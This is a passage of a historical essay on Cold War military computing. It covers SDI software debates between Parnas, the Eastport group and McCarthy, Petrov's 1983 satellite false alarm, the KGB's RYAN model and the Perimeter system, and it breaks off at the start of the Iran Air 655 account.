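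Driving took much longer. Carnegie Mellon had built its own test vehicle, Navlab, which moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests. A successor built in the 1990s reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples. Roland and Shiman say the Strategic Computing programme had discounted them. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none got farther than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner averaged about 19 miles an hour, roughly half the top speed in the 1983 plan. This success came 13 years after the date the planners had set for a vehicle that could carry out reconnaissance.

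Flying took longer still. In 2020 a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, although it had perfect information about his aircraft's position. In 2023 AI programs flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The programs had learned by practising in simulators, so nobody had to write down a pilot's knowledge as thousands of rules.

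## The software for the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, seven months before DARPA published its plan for machine intelligence, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His request led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, which researched weapons to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Many of the weapons would be in orbit, and computers would have to run the whole battle in about half an hour. In June 1985 one of the programme's advisers on computing resigned because he believed nobody would ever be able to trust the software.

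### What the computers had to do

More than 50 scientists and engineers, led by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether such a defence was possible. The largest attack they considered had more than 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, according to *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense's public summary of their work. The times in the table come from *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme on computing.

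| Phase of flight | Time available | Work for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | Several minutes | Detect the launches, work out where the missiles are going and assign weapons to them |
| Midcourse, in space | 20 to 30 minutes | Track every object, pick out the warheads and share out the interceptors |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | As little as 40 seconds | Find the warheads that got past the earlier defences and fire at them |

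The first few minutes would matter most. A rising missile is large, fragile and easy to detect by the heat of its engines. After the engines stop, the missile releases a vehicle called a bus, which sends about ten warheads along slightly different paths. Fletcher's team expected future missiles to carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying one missile early could save the defence from dealing with 100 objects or more. In space, no air slows a light decoy, so it travels just like a heavy warhead. The defence could tell them apart once they re-entered the atmosphere, but it would then have less than a minute left.

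The computers would keep a record of every threatening object from launch to destruction and pass that record from one sensor to the next. They would also assign weapons to targets, check which shots had hit, and reassign the weapons whenever the situation changed, for example if the enemy destroyed a satellite. A satellite weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface, so if all the Soviet missiles took off from one place, only about one satellite in 40 would be close enough to fire at them as they rose.

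Fletcher's team wanted several layers of defence. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of the warheads that reach it, only 0.1 percent get through all three, or 30 out of 30,000. As with dual phenomenology, this figure depends on the layers failing independently. But the layers would share tracking data, so a single software fault could weaken all of them. If each layer missed half its targets, 3,750 warheads would get through.

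### Ten million lines of code

The team thought the software would be harder to develop than the hardware. They estimated its size as "order of 10 million lines of code", and all of it had to work reliably, safely and predictably. The computers would have to run for ten years without maintenance.

Later estimates were higher. By 1990 some analysts expected more than 40 million lines, according to Air Force captain Adams's master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. The thesis also reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the program would far exceed anything before it. These numbers were rough guesses, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons that the software would control.

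A program's size matters partly because fixing errors can introduce new ones. Adams cites estimates that 5 to 50 percent of fixes introduce a new error. A program with 10,000 errors would therefore need about 10,500 fixes at the lower rate and 20,000 at the higher one, and programmers would have to find each error before fixing it.

Fletcher's team was fairly cautious about the software. It listed the tools for writing battle-management software among the problems that would probably need 10 to 20 years of research, and said that no informed decision to develop the system would be possible before the end of the decade. The team still finished "with a sense of optimism". The Pentagon's head of research went further in his covering letter, saying he was confident that American ingenuity would make the president's vision a reality, although the study justified only funding research.

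### Who would decide to fire?

DARPA had expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems in a defence against nuclear missiles, because people would be too slow. But it also expected the factors affecting each decision to be very complex and unpredictable, and it had just argued in its plan that computers cope badly with the unpredictable. DARPA also mentioned that commanders were particularly worried about autonomous systems during the change from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly.

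Fletcher's team left the decision to release weapons to authorities outside the defence system, but they would have very little time to decide during the boost phase. In March 1980 American officers needed a five-minute Threat Assessment Conference to establish that Soviet missiles launched near the Kurile Islands did not threaten North America. A defence that waited that long might have missed its best chance to fire. Officials could give permission in advance during a crisis, but the computer would then have to tell a test from an attack by itself.

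A mistake would do less direct harm than launching Garwin's fifty missiles. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that none of the proposed space-based weapons could damage anything on the ground, and thought that a purely defensive force might need less human control than nuclear missiles. That is reasonable, but destroying a Soviet test missile or satellite launcher by mistake would still be dangerous, especially in a crisis, because Soviet leaders might take it for the first shot of a war.

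### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas was a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada and one of ten members of the programme's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and said he had never objected to defence research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, the panel paid its members $1,000 a day.

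Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* then published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge bends slightly more under a slightly heavier lorry, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. Software can behave completely differently when one digit changes. In 1980, for example, a faulty chip turned a NORAD report of no missiles into a report of 200.

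Testing every case is impossible for a large program. If a program's behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions, it has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. Computer hardware also has huge numbers of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Software lacks this repetition, and although programmers can divide it into modules and check each one, Parnas thought people could not fully understand all the ways the modules might interact.

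Large programs do work. In his account, they work because programmers expect to make mistakes and spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Much of the correcting happens after delivery. He had known programmers to travel to Navy ships by helicopter to make corrections, and he described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

### Why missile defence was a harder case

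Programmers would have few such chances to learn from errors in missile defence software. They would have to write it using assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could invalidate some of them on the day of the battle. The designers of the Thule radar were able to fix their software after the moon set off a false alarm. The first realistic test of missile defence software would be a nuclear war, which would be too short for anyone to correct the program.

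The programmers also could not know how much computing the battle would require, or how much of the system would survive to do it. Decoys would add to the objects the system had to track, and it would lose computers whenever it lost satellites. Each calculation would still have a strict deadline, because an interceptor has to fire before its target is out of reach.

Parnas had seen software survive equipment failures only when the likely failures were known from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. In a nuclear attack, an intelligent enemy would try to cause many failures at once.

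David Parnas expected better programming methods to help, but not enough. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing military program using the methods that academics recommended. The project should have taken two to four years but was still going on in 1985. He learned from it that even good methods depend on experience with similar systems, and he said there was none for the Strategic Defense Initiative. He slightly overstated this, because the United States had built Safeguard, a ground-based missile defence, in the 1970s, though Safeguard had no weapons in orbit and never faced an attack.

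He concluded that, because of the demands on the system and the lack of realistic tests, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work on the day, but nobody could know that in advance. He went further when he told the Los Angeles Times that research on the programme was going to fail and that he did not believe anybody would build the system. His essays support his claim that the software could not be trusted much better than they support these predictions, which also depended on money, politics and the weapons themselves.

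### Three proposed rescues

Supporters hoped that new technology would solve the software problem. Parnas considered artificial intelligence first, and distinguished two meanings of the term. One was any program that solves a problem previously requiring human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no general method in it that he could apply to missile defence. The other was programming with rules taken from human experts, which he called dangerous. Programmers add a rule each time they find a case that the existing rules do not cover, and nobody can predict how the resulting program will behave.

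Missile defence lacked the human experts whose rules an expert system would need. David Parnas asked whether any human could look at objects flying through space and reliably pick out the warheads. If nobody could, nobody could supply the rules. His scepticism about such rules held up well, since DARPA's expert systems failed to grow as planned. He cited statistical speech recognition as an example of AI that did not rely on expert rules, and the statistical approach succeeded. Statistical methods would have struggled with missile defence too, because they need examples to learn from, and the United States was unlikely to obtain data on Soviet decoys.

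Automatic programming meant describing what a program should do and letting a computer write it. The term dated from the 1940s, when it meant having a computer punch the holes in a paper tape. Parnas thought it had always been a euphemism for using a higher-level language than programmers already had. Each new language left them less detail to handle and prevented some errors. But somebody still had to describe the task correctly, and nobody had the information to do that for SDI.

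He objected to program verification for the same reason. SDI had no specification to prove the program against, and even a complete one might be wrong. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a program of 10 million lines would be at least 20,000 times as long. Most of the proofs also assumed that the hardware worked. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he considered its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

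The missing specification is a more serious objection than the limit on size. Methods of proof can improve, but the specification depends on what an enemy decides to build.

### The case for a looser design

The rest of the panel finished its work in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group. When Parnas resigned, one member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, had told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the system was "either feasible or infeasible". Seitz later did much of the work of putting the group's report together.

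The group accepted much of what Parnas had said and thanked him by name. They expected any program of this size to contain errors, and they did not expect a breakthrough that would let people write 10 million lines without any. They did not think AI, automatic programming or verification would be enough. They also considered most of the designs proposed so far infeasible because they required overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, for less than 5 percent of the cost.

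But the group blamed the designs and thought a different one could work. A magazine article had claimed that the defence would need to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. The group answered that an army's commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier, and proposed dividing the satellites into small battle groups that could fight on their own. Satellites within a few hundred kilometres of each other might exchange detailed measurements 100 times a second, but they would send higher headquarters only a summary, about once a second. A satellite has no immediate use for the details of a battle far outside its range.

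Without central control, two satellites may fire at the same missile. The group's preliminary simulations suggested that satellites choosing their own targets would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system, or 1,200 instead of 1,000. In return, the software would not need a single, consistent picture of the whole battle, and an error in one group of satellites would affect only that group. If the estimate was right, this was probably a good tradeoff, because buying extra interceptors is easier than getting complex software to work.

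The design would also keep some human control. Each battle group would need permission to fire, and commanders could choose to arm only some of them if the attack was small.

The group made the more ambitious claim that testing one battle group thoroughly would show how all of them would perform. It compared them to the American missile force, which people trust even though nobody has ever tested it all at once. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 percent to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

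This works for faults that occur at random, such as a broken sensor, but not if the enemy finds a weakness that every battle group shares. Suppose a battle group destroys 80 percent of its targets in tests, but its software cannot recognise a new Soviet decoy. The same decoy will fool every other battle group running that software, on the same day. The study group proposed having different companies write different programs. It admitted that programmers working separately might still make the same mistakes, and recommended research on how often this happened. The companies would also all be relying on the same American intelligence about Soviet decoys.

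Some tasks could not be divided. During midcourse, for example, the system would have to detect that a large number of warheads were heading for one area and give them priority. The group conceded that this was hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulations. It wanted separate teams to invent attacks for the simulations, which would reduce but not eliminate the risk of overlooking an attack.

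The looser design was a strong reply to Parnas's worries about size and complexity, but a much weaker one to his worry about an unpredictable enemy. The group's main conclusion was also more confident than its evidence allowed. They wrote that the necessary computing was within reach of technology that "could be developed within the next several years". In the same report, they said that no law or formula could accurately predict whether a large software project would succeed, and that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were decades behind the state of the art.

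### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics were claiming to know far too much. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of drafts from July 1985, he wrote that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. Verification might take great effort and a long time, he argued, but the programme had time because the weapons were not ready either. Engineers could build simulations more demanding than any real attack and prove parts of the program correct. He added that the enemy's decoys would also depend on software and would be just as hard to debug.

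McCarthy was right that nobody had proved the task impossible. He was also right that 10 million lines was "as good or bad as any other" figure until somebody had chosen the weapons, so anyone who argued that a program that long could never work was relying on a guess about its length.

But Parnas had not relied on such a law. He was making an engineering judgement about whether people could know that the software worked, and showing that success was possible was not enough to answer it. McCarthy's simulations and proofs would both need a description of the attack. McCarthy recognised that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the enemy's weapons, but he did not explain how anyone could specify that.

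His best evidence was the telephone network. According to the drafts, AT&T's program for electronic switching was about 10 million instructions long and structurally more complex than the one for SDI. It worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. If this account is accurate, it is a serious counterexample to the view that large software cannot work the first time.

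The comparison is limited because AT&T knew how people used telephones, and its customers were not trying to defeat the switches. If some calls had failed on the first day, engineers could have corrected the program that week. But the example does show that size and the lack of a complete test are not enough to rule a system out. Parnas's case therefore rests mainly on the hostile and unknown conditions the software would face.

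Neither side was entirely disinterested. McCarthy wrote that the critics were going beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. Parnas wrote that everyone on the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. He had given up that income himself, which is evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right.

### Was an imperfect defence enough?

Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of the goal. Parnas took literally the president's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. That would require extremely high confidence in the defence, because a few dozen warheads could destroy the country's largest cities. McCarthy wrote in his drafts that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. Adams reports that Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, similarly thought any progress towards a full defence would be a major accomplishment.

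On this view, the defence has to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. Suppose he needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying each American missile silo. If the defence stops half the warheads and he cannot predict which half, no warhead will reach about a quarter of the silos. He can no longer count on a successful first strike, even though thousands of warheads may still get through.

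Parnas's argument only slightly weakens the case for this more modest goal. If the Americans cannot know how well their software works, Soviet planners cannot know either, and their uncertainty may be enough to deter them. But American leaders would be equally uncertain and could not safely give up their own missiles for a defence they did not trust, so nuclear weapons would remain as important as before. The Soviet Union could also respond by building more missiles and decoys, and Fletcher's team expected countermeasures of some kind.

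An imperfect defence might therefore have been useful, but it was not what Reagan had promised. Some people told Parnas privately that the software could not work but that the programme would still pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to spend public money on a system that the researchers themselves did not expect to work.

### What became of the programme

By 1990 the programme's managers had adopted the smaller goal, at least at first. Adams describes a three-phase plan whose first phase would only reduce Soviet planners' confidence in an attack. It included satellites to detect launches and track warheads, interceptors in space and on the ground, and a command centre whose tasks included "human decisionmaking". In 1988 the organisation had also set up a National Test Bed to simulate battles, as the Eastport group had recommended, though the group had not wanted all such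 work to be done there.

The weapons were as difficult to develop as the software. According to Time, seven years of research had shown that no system could provide the impenetrable shield Reagan had imagined. Engineers had tested and discarded a "warehouse full of Buck Rogers technology", including X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. The latest hope was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put large numbers of small interceptors in orbit. A Senate staff member compared it to a desperate last-minute pass in football.

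Nobody built the full system, as Parnas had predicted. This is only weak evidence for his argument about software, because the project never got far enough for the battle-management program to stop it. The Eastport design was not properly tested either. Missile-defence software was used in a real war in 1991, but it ran the much smaller Patriot system, and its engineers could send out corrections between attacks.

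## Soviet warning satellites, the RYAN model and the Perimeter system

Soviet leaders took the Strategic Defense Initiative more seriously than David Parnas did. Later in March 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov responded in Pravda that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first with nuclear weapons. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) uses East European archives to show that Warsaw Pact planners feared accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force and Reagan's missile defense would stop the rest. Many of these men had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941.

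Soviet fear of another surprise attack shaped three computer systems. The Oko satellites looked for missile launches, the RYAN programme looked for signs that the West was preparing to attack, and Perimeter would order retaliation if an attack cut off the country's leaders.

### Looking for missiles at the edge of the Earth

Soviet radars could detect American land-based missiles only about 13 minutes before they landed, according to an estimate in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. A satellite that detected the launch could increase the warning time to about 30 minutes.

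*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how Oko was designed to detect American missile launches. Nine satellites in long, elliptical orbits took turns watching the missile fields from as high as 32,000 kilometres. Their infrared sensors could also pick up sunlight reflected from clouds and snow, so the designers placed the satellites where the missile fields lay near the visible edge of the Earth. At that angle, the reflected sunlight had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of the infrared, while a missile soon climbed above most of the air.

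High clouds were a problem because they too are above most of the air. They normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite like mirrors. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was directly between the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the Sun.

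Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, because they only inferred that there were high clouds over Montana. Later accounts are often more certain. Russia Matters, for example, writes that the alarm was "eventually traced" to sunlight on the tops of clouds. The explanation is probably right. Unlike the American designers, who had left the moon off their list before the Thule alarm, the Soviet designers knew about reflected sunlight and had chosen the viewing angle to avoid it. In this rare alignment, that angle made the problem much worse.

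### What Petrov did

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at a bunker south of Moscow, where officers checked the satellites' warnings before passing them to the main warning centre. The computer reported one American launch, then four more. Miles describes a "mass launch", and The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes "numerous" missiles. The difference matters because Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was that it showed so few missiles.

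In his account in the Sun Journal, Petrov said that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine above the control room. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. His legs felt weak. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that everyone was in shock for 15 seconds. He described "a funny feeling in my gut", and within about five minutes he decided that the alarm was false.

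The broadcaster RFE/RL lists three reasons why Petrov doubted the alarm: an American attack with only five missiles seemed odd, he did not entirely trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the radars give 13 minutes' warning, they detect nothing for the first 17 minutes, even in a real attack. The lack of radar confirmation was therefore no evidence either way after five minutes, though it could have reassured him later.

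Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was much better, but it depended on the assumption, which he had learned in training, that an American attack would be massive. A few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership would have looked much like what he saw. If the fault had shown hundreds or thousands of missiles, as the faulty chip at NORAD did, he also would have needed another reason to doubt the warning.

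### How close was a launch?

In the popular version, Petrov broke the rules by telling nobody and so prevented a nuclear war. The Conversation says he decided "not [to] inform his superiors". The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says people credit him with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack.

The first part is almost certainly wrong. According to Peace Magazine, the alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues think this is possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. Chatham House, a research institute in London, says he reported the warning as a false alarm, and Miles adds that the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. So Petrov gave his superiors his opinion of the warning rather than hiding it from them.

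It is harder to say what would have happened if he had called the warning real. Pavel Podvig argues in Russian Forces (2022) that the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its soil. In 2000, he and his co-authors had been less sure. They wrote that the arrangements for authorising a launch at the time were unclear, and called the incident "all but disastrous".

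Soviet forces could have fired quickly once ordered to. The advisory board estimated that 95 percent of the missiles in silos could launch within several minutes, and during exercises some had left their silos within three minutes of an order. Chatham House suggests that a confirmed warning might have led to a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the command system to carry a launch order without giving one. The leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, and within about 15 minutes the radars would have shown no incoming missiles.

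A more likely danger was that Soviet forces would have gone on alert and the Americans would have noticed. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and neither government trusted the other. Petrov's judgement was therefore valuable even if it did not prevent a nuclear war by itself.

Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the military had rushed the system into service. The Soviet Union apparently accepted that the system had a fault. The next year it seems to have stationed another satellite over the Atlantic, so that it could always see the American missile fields from two very different angles and sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. This removed one cause of false alarms, but both satellites still relied on infrared light, like those in Garwin's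 plan.

### RYAN's score

RYAN, or VRYAN in some documents, is short for the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to the advisory board, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the RYAN computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

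The model gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What the KGB's experts thought it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

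The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, once a month.

A score like this measures relative strength, but the KGB used it to judge whether the Americans might attack. Suppose the Soviet Union starts at 60, its power grows by 2 percent a year and American power grows by 5 percent. After ten years the score is about 45, even though the Soviet Union is stronger than before and nobody in Washington has planned a war. The KGB treated a low score as a sign of danger because it assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, and data on currency reserves could not test that assumption.

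Factors that decided a war in 1945 could also mislead in a nuclear one. The advisory board thought that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans called for. That was a serious shortfall for military planners, but an American president would hardly have considered it safe to face about 1,500 warheads. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, made much the same point in September 1983, when he wrote that the defending side would always keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage.

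The declassified review contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks if the score fell below 40, but censors removed the passage that might show where the claim came from. The board itself found that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans. It suspected that the leaders trusted the model because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. This is plausible, but their training is not evidence that they trusted it.

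### Secretaries, blood banks and livestock

RYAN also became a huge intelligence-gathering effort. In May 1981 Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He ordered a special institute to work out what to look for and to have the first instructions ready by November. Some officers in the field thought the short deadline produced badly designed questions.

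The KGB and its allies considered signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, changes in when secretaries arrived for work, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Stations in America also had to watch the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. Some of these signs made sense, because a government expecting a nuclear war might well stock up on blood, but most also had ordinary explanations.

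The Warsaw Pact services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. If each indicator had a 5 percent chance of appearing in any peacetime fortnight, about 15 would appear on average. An analyst who did not know that this was normal would find 15 signs of war alarming.

In February 1983 Moscow told the KGB's stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. The rule was reasonable in principle, because analysts need reports of nothing happening to know what normal looks like, but it encouraged officers to send whatever they could find. The political officers in London did not believe an American attack was imminent, and two of them complained that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand.

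Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their reports could reinforce the fears that had led Moscow to ask for them. Like the advisers who graded hamlets in Vietnam, the officers knew what their superiors wanted to hear about, but the KGB's rules pushed them to report bad news rather than good.

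### Was RYAN working in 1983?

Miles doubts that there was much of a system to trust. In his account, RYAN was still a research project at a KGB institute in 1983, and officials usually called it a "problem" rather than an "operation" until early 1985. They had not agreed which indicators to use or how to weigh them. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

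This is hard to reconcile with a model whose results had gone to the Politburo every month since about 1979. The two accounts may describe different parts of the programme, with one computer program comparing national power while scientists were still developing another to process warning signs. The advisory board relied partly on secret sources whose names are still blacked out, whereas Miles relied largely on East German and Czechoslovak files, which contain only what Moscow chose to share. The KGB's own archives are mostly closed.

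Miles also found many people who did not trust the machine. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, noted that American computers often mistook flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet scientists' systems deserved the same suspicion. Many intelligence officials in the Soviet bloc disliked the RYAN computer, so the bloc as a whole was not overconfident in it.

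### The war scare of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. According to a well-known account, Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first. In one version, quoted in War on the Rocks (2021), Steve Blank claimed in Defense One that the superpowers came close to accidental nuclear war "because of computer models".

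American intelligence at first judged otherwise, reporting in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote that estimate, later said the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The advisory board sharply criticised this confidence in 1990, noting that Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert and that the Soviets had flown over 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

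The board's best criticism was that analysts should have estimated both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the Soviet alarm was mostly propaganda. But if there was even a one-in-five chance that the fear was real, the government needed to know, because treating real fear as a bluff could help start a war.

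Other documents suggest that the fear was generally real. The National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech in which Andropov said that the KGB's main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The Archive concluded that senior Soviet officials were afraid of a first strike in 1983 "to varying degrees". In another posting, it argues that new features of Able Archer matched signs on the KGB's list.

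But people can fear a war in the coming years without expecting one within days. Miles found that East German and Czechoslovak intelligence had understood the exercise well and described it as an exercise. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone expecting a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters.

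The claim that the Kremlin nearly panicked comes mainly from Gordievsky, who remembered urgent telegrams arriving in London on 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found the telegram that he said described the start of preparations for a first strike. Miles's case has weaknesses too. Many of his witnesses were former Soviet officials who had reasons to remember themselves as calm. He also treats the General Staff's quick acceptance of Petrov's judgement as proof that it did not expect an attack, but frightened officers might also have accepted it quickly, out of relief that the five missiles were a mistake.

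Many Soviet leaders probably feared that the United States might one day strike first, but few if any thought Able Archer was that attack. There is even less evidence that a computer brought them close to war. No known document shows that a RYAN score caused the alert in November, or that anyone proposed to launch missiles because of one.

### Perimeter, or the Dead Hand

The Soviet Union might not have been able to retaliate if its leaders died. According to the advisory board, probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in a surprise attack they might have ten minutes to do so. If they failed, the missiles would "sit by, helpless". Three general secretaries, all in poor health, died between November 1982 and March 1985. By Soviet calculations, the new Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The board thought their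 range was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet planners did not believe this.

Outsiders know about the Soviet Perimeter system mainly from Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993; Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command links; and Hoffman's 2009 history, *The Dead Hand*. The Soviet and Russian governments have never published the system's rules, so the details are uncertain.

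In these accounts, Perimeter could send launch orders only after several things had happened:

- The leadership had switched it on, presumably during a crisis.
- Sensors that measured light, radiation, air pressure and tremors in the ground had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
- The links to the General Staff had gone dead.
- Officers on duty in a deep bunker had acted on the authority that then passed to them.

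The officers would launch command rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket successfully sent a launch order to an intercontinental missile, and the system went into service early in 1985.

The false alarm of September 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter, because sunlight on a cloud cannot set off seismic sensors or cut the links to headquarters. This is a great advantage over launch on warning. But the two technical conditions are not independent, because a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might meet both. During a crisis, the system might already be switched on. The outcome would then depend on the officers in the bunker, and it isn't clear whether they could refuse to launch or only had to follow a checklist.

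Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered and rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter, in which a computer would send the launch orders without any officers. People often call this version "Dead Hand", which is why many popular accounts describe Perimeter as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. If the reports are right, the officials had the computer check whether the country had been attacked but left the launch orders to people. Those people would have had very little information beyond what the computer gave them, so they were a weaker safeguard than they might seem.

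### Could it have made war less likely?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely because it gave leaders a reason to wait. Suppose satellites report an attack and a Soviet leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the report is true. Launching would probably start a nuclear war by mistake, but if he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait for better evidence and still expect retaliation if he is killed. In 2019, American analysts argued for a similar system on different grounds.

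Yarynich's argument holds even though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to calm them. The secrecy is a good objection to Perimeter as a deterrent, since a secret threat cannot deter anyone.

A better objection is that Perimeter could ease the pressure to fire first only if leaders trusted that the command rockets would work and that enough missiles would survive. A leader who believed that retaliation was certain might also take more risks in a crisis. No public record shows a Soviet leader waiting because of Perimeter, so the argument that it helped leaders wait is plausible but untested.

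Perimeter probably still exists. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved, but worried that a first strike might leave it few missiles to launch. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it still needs officers to send the orders. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an argument on social media, and the next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

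## Aegis and Patriot in combat, 1988 to 2003

Aegis and Patriot were smaller American systems that, unlike Perimeter and the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, were used in combat. Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot is an Army missile system that defends places on land such as ports and air bases. Aegis kept a second-by-second record of its data, so after one disaster investigators could compare what the computers had shown with what the crew had believed.

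### Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. On the morning of 3 July, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The scheduled flight to Dubai was running 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

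The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
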